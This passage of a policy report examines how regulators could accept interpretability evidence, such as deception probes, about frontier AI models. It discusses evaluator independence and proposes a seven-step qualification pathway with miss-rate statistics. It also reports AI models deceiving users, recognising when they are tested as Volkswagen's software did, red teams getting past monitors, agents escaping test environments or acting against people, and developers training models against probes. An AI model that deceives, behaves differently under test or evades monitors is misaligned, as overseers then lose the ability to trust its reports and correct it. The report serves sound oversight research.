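But outsiders can't tell whether the benchmarks measure the right things. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. The public can't comment on a classified threshold, as it could on the requirements for the 787's battery. The NSA could adopt a new method much faster than a standards committee, but other regulators wouldn't learn what the method had replaced or how well it had worked.

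The main US civilian testing body has also stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (November 2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The body is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent leader. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

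In August, Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Those reports let outsiders examine the government's tests as well as the models. Without them, a state auditor or foreign regulator that wants to use the center's methods has much less information to work from.

### Voluntary testing in the UK

The UK has more testing capacity than the US center but no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before and after release by agreement with the developers. It had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

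In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in this arrangement, two of which concern evidence directly. Nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently, and developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release. The UK could close either gap and leave the other open. A developer could avoid a verification requirement by making no claims, and without verification, officials might have to take the developer's word for any results it provided before release.

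The House of Commons committee also points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when government and company assessments differ. For example, AISI's interpretability tools might suggest that a model has a hidden objective, while the company's behavioural evaluations find nothing wrong. AISI is not a regulator, so it can't rule that its own evidence outweighs the company's, and the committee found that the UK lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.

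The committee believes that the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. Its suggestions include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Such a duty would state an outcome and leave the method open, as the FAA's small-airplane rules do, so somebody would still have to judge the methods, and it isn't obvious who. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but that no single body coordinates them. New powers may also take a while, since Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

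### Who can be a trusted evaluator?

Most of these regimes depend on somebody independent to check developers' claims, and people disagree about who that should be.

Government testers don't need developers' money, but they can come under political pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties could bring the center more attention and funding. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to assess models for the NSA, because these centers have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for income. But they do depend on government agencies, so they could still come under political pressure.

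Private evaluators may depend financially on the developers they test. The EU's Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but it doesn't specify how much business from one developer would make a testing firm dependent. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could easily get most of its income from one or two of them.

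Qualified evaluators may also be hard to find. Under the Code, a developer may continue without one if it searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The British government wants to increase the supply. Clark (2025), then a technology minister, announced a plan for a "world-leading AI assurance market", and the Commons committee sees assurance as a possible export. More firms would ease the shortage, but developers who choose and pay their own evaluators have a reason to prefer lenient ones.

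Nonprofit evaluators such as METR depend on developers for access. Anthropic gave METR internal data for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, then redacted parts of METR's report. In November 2026 the chair of the Commons committee asked about the redactions. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic refused to provide the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

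Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But members of Parliament now have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they can't see. An interpretability study could raise the same problem if checking it required activations or training data that the developer wanted to keep secret.

### Does any regime decide what a new method is worth?

None of these laws or testers has a procedure for accepting a new kind of evidence. The EU comes closest, because its AI Office can demand a developer's reasons for using a method, test the model itself and challenge the developer's conclusions. But the AI Office reviews the case for a whole model, so it could find a Model Report satisfactory without deciding whether a deception probe added anything. The next developer to use a probe would then have no precedent to cite.

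Neither the Code nor SB 53 sets up a process like the FDA's for qualifying a single tool, or even one like the FAA's for issue papers. The NSA's decisions are secret, and AISI cannot make binding ones. For now, a developer decides how much weight to give its probe, and officials may never have to say whether they agree.

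## What would a pathway for AI look like, and would it work?

Researchers, companies and advocacy groups have proposed several ways to improve the evidence about frontier models. Most deal with how developers should present their evidence or who should check it, with less about when a new method may replace an old one. Procedures from aviation and medicine could fill much of that gap, but AI models differ from airplanes and drugs in ways that make some steps harder.

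### What others propose

Buhl and colleagues want developers to write a safety case before major decisions such as a release, and an independent party to review it. Regulators could eventually use safety cases to check compliance. Safety cases allow new methods, because a developer may use any evidence it can defend. But the argument has to be about outcomes, so a developer that ran the best available tests would still have to explain why passing them shows that the system is safe enough.

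Their sample safety case also expires. A model can improve after release, through better prompting, new software around it or more training, so the case includes a margin for improvement. Once the improvement exceeds that margin, the developer must write a new case.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation earlier, before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal to build towards. It accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

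A second group of proposals concerns auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which accompanied the launch of AVERI, an institute for independent AI audits, describes four "AI Assurance Levels". Higher levels give more confidence in an audit's findings, and the paper recommends the first as a baseline for frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Level 1 roughly matches today's limited outside testing, in which testers have restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade". Although the levels grade audits rather than the methods auditors use, checking a deception probe would take a level above the first, because an auditor with restricted access probably can't read a model's activations.

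The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address the problem that developers choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examines which company. This would remove much of the auditors' incentive to be lenient. However, the fees would be voluntary, and developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to pay them. The clearinghouse would also need a way to tell whether an accredited auditor's tools work.

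The UK's AISI has a more modest plan and isn't seeking to make anything mandatory. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) sets out how the institute would work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI reports that rapid progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model.

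### A pathway in seven steps

The pathway below is this report's own synthesis of these proposals, the FAA's issue papers, the FDA's qualification of tools and the degrees of reliance described earlier.

1. The regulator states the requirement as an outcome, without naming a method.
2. When a developer proposes a new method, the regulator opens a record of the method and the disputed points.
3. The regulator qualifies the method for one context of use.
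4. Developers run it beside the existing behavioural evaluations, without credit.
5. If the method does well, the regulator grants it bounded credit, naming the test it may replace.
6. The credit has a review date, and the regulator lists in advance what would end it sooner.
7. A committee turns the method into a standard only after independent teams have repeated the results.

A method could stop at any step. Many useful ones might never get past the fourth.

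### The requirement and the record

Suppose the requirement is that a model must not knowingly misreport its completed work to users more than once in 10,000 tasks. The figure is an example, but somebody has to choose one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm as the first gap in British AI policy. Until the requirement is stated, a regulator can't say how much a probe helps to meet it.

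The word "knowingly" also matters, because a behavioural evaluation can count false reports but can't easily separate lies from mistakes. Without that word in the requirement, interpretability evidence would have little to add. The regulator should decide whether it cares about lies or all false reports before anyone proposes a method.

The record would then set out what the developer wants the probe accepted as evidence of, what evidence exists and who disagrees. Outsiders should be able to comment on the test plan as well as the requirement, since the weakness in the 787 battery's certification was in a test plan the public never saw. Parts of the record may have to stay secret, but the regulator can still publish the list of unresolved questions.

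One objection is that developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. California's law and the FAA's certification of the 787 both relied on companies' expertise for this reason.

A regulator can test a probe without being able to invent one, though. It needs test cases that the developer hasn't seen, which people outside the company can build. It also needs access to the model's activations and an account of how the developer trained the probe. If the developer refuses access, the regulator can decline to count the probe's results as evidence.

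This helps only partly, because the pool of experts is small and many of them move between the same organizations. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Outside reviewers may therefore share some of the developers' blind spots, even when the developers don't pay them.

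### Qualifying a method for a model that soon changes

The FDA took more than five and a half years to qualify the biopsy tool AIM-NASH, but a deception probe fitted to one frontier model might be out of date within months.

To get around this, the regulator could approve the procedure for making the probe, much as the FDA approves predetermined change control plans. The procedure would specify the training examples, the layers to read, the test cases and the pass mark. For each new model, the developer would refit the probe, run the approved test and submit the result.

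The recipe also needs limits like those in the sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues. A modest update might need only a new run of the test, while a new design that processes information differently would need a new qualification. Nobody knows exactly where to draw this line. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracks the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent misbehaving. It reports that many are weakening, some faster than the AISI researchers had anticipated. Regulators therefore shouldn't assume that a recipe that worked on last year's models will work on this year's.

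So speed is a serious problem, but probably not a fatal one for small changes. For large changes, the regulator has to be willing to let the credit lapse until somebody redoes the work.

### Twenty models without a miss

To see how much testing qualification should take, suppose an independent team takes a developer's model and makes 20 model organisms from it, each trained to deceive users in a different way. The team mixes them with 20 honest versions, and the developer doesn't know which are which. Everyone agrees beforehand that a model counts as "flagged" if the probe fires on more than 5% of its answers to a fixed set of tasks. A miss is a deceptive model that the probe doesn't flag.

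The honest versions are necessary because a probe that fired on everything would never miss.

Suppose the probe flags all 20 deceptive models and none of the honest ones. Its miss rate could still be well above zero. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent models is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With a true miss rate of 5%, the probe would get through 20 models without a miss 36% of the time. At 10% it would do so 12% of the time, and at 14% about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 14% the 95% upper bound, because any higher miss rate would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. In general, the bound after *n* models without a miss is

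*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Independent deceptive models, no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 20 raises the bound to about 22%. To get it down to 1% despite one miss, the team would need 473 models instead of 299.

### Why more prompts don't help

Putting 10,000 prompts to one model doesn't measure the same thing as building 299 models, though a developer might object that building so many is absurd when it can run the prompts in an afternoon.

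Suppose the probe works perfectly on 90% of deceptive models and fails completely on the other 10%, perhaps because they represent deception in a form the probe can't read. If the developer tests one deceptive model chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that the probe will detect the lie in all 10,000 answers. The developer would then know a lot about that model but would have learned nothing about the 10% on which the probe fails. If the developer tests 20 models instead, the chance of overlooking the problem falls from 90% to 12%.

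Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If a team tests *n* models with *k* prompts each, the results are worth about as much as

*nk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent observations, where *ρ* measures how similar the results are within one model. It runs from 0, when prompts to the same model are no more alike than prompts to different ones, to 1, when one prompt tells you everything. With *ρ* at 0.5, 10,000 prompts to one model are worth about two independent observations. The same 10,000 prompts spread over 20 models are worth about 40.

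The models also have to be independent of each other. AuditBench has 56 models, but they share 14 hidden behaviors. If a tool does equally well or badly on every version of a behavior, the effective sample is 14. Getting every model right would then put an upper bound of 19% on the tool's miss rate, compared with about 5% for 56 independent models. All 56 also come from one base model, so they provide no direct evidence about how the tool would work on another.

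Whether a shared base model is a problem depends on the context of use. A probe meant for one company's model should be tested on variants of that model. A claim that the recipe works for frontier models in general would need tests on several base models from several companies.

### Which flaws the bound covers

Even with 299 models, the test would only bound the miss rate for flaws like those the team planted. The calculation treats the test models as a random sample from a larger group, roughly the deceptive models that this team would make with these training methods. A model that learned to deceive by accident during ordinary training doesn't belong to that group, and the earlier research on model organisms suggests that such a flaw may be harder to detect.

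This can change a regulator's conclusion. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model deceives its users, the probe never raises false alarms, and it finds no deception in this model. If the probe misses 14% of deceptive models, the chance falls to 1.5%. But if it misses 80% of those with natural flaws, the chance falls only to about 8%. The regulator can't determine from the 20 test models which figure is right.

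A team can reduce the problem by using several training methods and keeping some of them out of the probe's training examples. Several teams would be better than one. The best option would be a collection of natural cases that investigators have confirmed in some other way, such as from training data or records of what an agent did. That collection would start very small, so for some years the regulator would have to treat the 14% as the best case.

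Control evidence has the same counting problem. If a red team makes 1,000 attempts to get past a monitor using one trick, the monitor's success on all of them is close to a single observation, so the regulator should count independent attack strategies. Control evidence does have one advantage over the probe, because the red team always knows what it tried to do and can tell when the monitor missed it.

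### Volkswagen and the trial without credit

In the fourth step, developers run the probe alongside their behavioural evaluations but don't use its readings to replace any of them. This step is partly meant to deal with models that recognize when they are being tested.

Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. In a laboratory test, for example, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

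Repeating the official test would never have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit group, measured the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted using the software after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The EU later added a road test to its laboratory test.

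Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, whereas a model might learn to act differently under test without anyone intending it. A model also has many more clues to go on than the position of a steering wheel. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent it had placed in a closed test environment had worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

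The remedy is similar in principle. The developer can run the probe on a sample of ordinary use and compare the readings with those from tests. If the probe fires much more often in use, the tests have probably missed something. Interpretability evidence has an advantage here, because the same probe works in both settings and the developer doesn't have to stage anything.

But portable equipment measures nitrogen oxides directly, while a probe's reading is only a sign of deception that somebody has to confirm. In the first section's example, the probe monitors a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and it misses five of those among the roughly 990,000 answers it doesn't flag. A reviewer would have to read nearly 200,000 unflagged answers, on average, to find one miss, and would have to recognize the lie on sight. The trial would therefore reveal false alarms fairly quickly but hardly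 any misses, so it can't replace the model organisms.

Reviewers would also be reading people's conversations, which many users and some privacy laws would not allow without safeguards.

### Bounded credit, and evidence as cover

If the trial goes well, a sensible first credit would be small. For example, when a developer makes a minor update to a model that has already had a full assessment, a clean probe result could replace half of the behavioural tests for deception. The developer would still run the full set on every new base model and on a random sample of updates. Those full tests might reveal a poor probe, and the laboratories would still know how to run them.

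Critics worry that companies and officials will use weak evidence to justify decisions it doesn't support. A company could announce that a model "passed a government-approved deception test", and most people wouldn't ask how often the test misses deception. Officials under pressure to approve a popular product might also welcome a technical reason to do so.

The regulator can forbid companies from advertising a result beyond its context of use, much as the FAA makes manufacturers of optional equipment state that nobody may take credit for it. The regulator can also record, before seeing any probe readings, whether the other evidence would justify the release. If it would not, a probe that may miss 14% of deceptive models should not change that conclusion.

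A regulator could go further by investigating every alarm from the start but giving clean readings no weight until the fifth step. This fits the evidence that interpretability tools are better at finding flaws than at ruling them out. But it would also discourage developers from running the probe, since the results could only hurt them. The regulator would probably have to require qualified probes, at least on developers' most capable models, because the companies most worried about the results would otherwise be the first to stop running them.

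None of this would stop a regulator determined to approve a model, but a public record would at least let people see afterwards what the regulator knew.

### Review without a long accident record

Aviation authorities can compare their predictions with decades of accidents. AI regulators have a few years of incidents, mostly involving models that nobody uses anymore, and they could not show that catastrophes are rare enough however long they waited.

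Experience with more common failures can accumulate quickly if somebody records them, because a popular model handles more conversations in a week than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* set out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. The three US agencies ask companies to validate their monitors, keep the evidence, notify the government and share information publicly.

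The most useful addition to the pathway would be a record of what each safeguard did during an incident. A regulator who reads that an agent escaped its test environment learns that incidents happen, but would also learn how well the probe works if the report included that it never raised an alert. Because the practices are voluntary, the record will probably have gaps. Companies with good monitors may also look worse than companies that notice nothing.

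The regulator shouldn't wait for incidents to review a method. It could have an independent team make 20 new deceptive models every six months and withdraw the probe's credit if it misses too many. The choice of trigger matters more than it might seem:

| Trigger | Chance that a good probe (1% miss rate) loses credit within two years | Chance that a poor probe (14% miss rate) loses credit at the first review |
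|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 55% | 95% |
| Two or more misses in one review | 7% | 79% |

The stricter trigger would remove a good probe more often than not. The looser trigger would keep most good probes and almost certainly remove the poor one within two years. A regulator might still prefer the stricter trigger if a missed deception could be disastrous.

The credit should also end immediately if the developer is found to have trained the model against the probe, which would make the probe's readings unreliable. OpenAI's proposal to require documentation during training makes such training more likely, because a developer that must show a good reading before continuing will be tempted to adjust the training until it gets one. The regulator could reduce the temptation by holding back a second probe that the developer never sees. The credit should end immediately, too, if the developer hasn't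 supplied the data by the review date.

AISI has shown that stopping and restarting is possible, at least for its own work. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests. By October it had made the changes and could resume most of its testing. A regulator would find this much harder with a product that millions of people use, but it could still name the conditions for a restart when it imposes a pause.

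### Standards after repetition

The last step is to set a standard so that the next developer doesn't have to repeat the whole process. This step is also the most likely to cause lock-in, so it should come only after other teams have confirmed the results with their own model organisms, not just by rerunning the first team's test.

An international group could organize this. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of government institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on best practice. Its members could each build a few dozen model organisms and test one another's tools, which would make a sample of 299 much more feasible. They would need a way to share dangerous models safely. Developers would also have to let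 foreign governments examine their models' activations, and some would certainly refuse.

Some things can be standardized earlier. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reports across countries. A common format for reporting how a probe was tested would be useful even if the probe later proved worthless, because it would let people compare failures. A common pass mark is riskier to set early, because developers would start to aim for it. Early choices also tend to last. *Trust but Verify* predicts that the decisions California makes now will shape how it manages AI risk for years.

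### Should strict standards come first?

Some people think this approach is too slow. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US policy, would have government agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The agencies would publish the levels within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies to check the safeguards. The proposal argues that without standards, regulators have no requirements for examiners to enforce.

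This would probably also improve the science, because developers have little reason to spend money on better evidence while they can release models without it. If a company had to show that a model was honest before releasing it, the company would assign many more people to working out how.

US car regulation gives this view some support. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut several exhaust pollutants by about 90% within a few years, although the industry had no practical way to do it. Congress and regulators postponed some deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. A gradual process might have taken much longer.

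However, people could already measure exhaust in 1970. They lacked a device to clean it, and a carmaker that built one could prove that it worked. For deception, the missing device is the measuring instrument. A strict rule can push companies to produce a convincing number, but it can't ensure that the number means anything. Volkswagen, for example, cheated on one of the strictest emissions standards in the world. A six-month deadline makes a bad number more likely.

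A regulator can therefore set a demanding requirement right away, and place the burden of proof on the developer, without deciding which test would show that the requirement is met. Control measures are also easier to require early than proof of a model's honesty, because an examiner can check that a monitor is running and try to get past it. According to Buhl and colleagues, safety cases spread after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to question detailed design rules, which hadn't encouraged companies to examine their systems as a whole. A list of required safeguards for AI could have the same fault if companies treated it as complete.

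Supporters of strict standards are right that a regulator should refuse approval when the evidence is too weak. If the pathway determines that a probe deserves very little credit, the developer still hasn't shown that it meets the requirement. EASA, for example, doesn't yet accept neural networks in the most critical aircraft functions. If an AI regulator has no power to refuse, developers can release their models however weak the evidence is, and they will have little reason to take part in the pathway, just as Volkswagen explained itself only when it had cars it couldn't sell.
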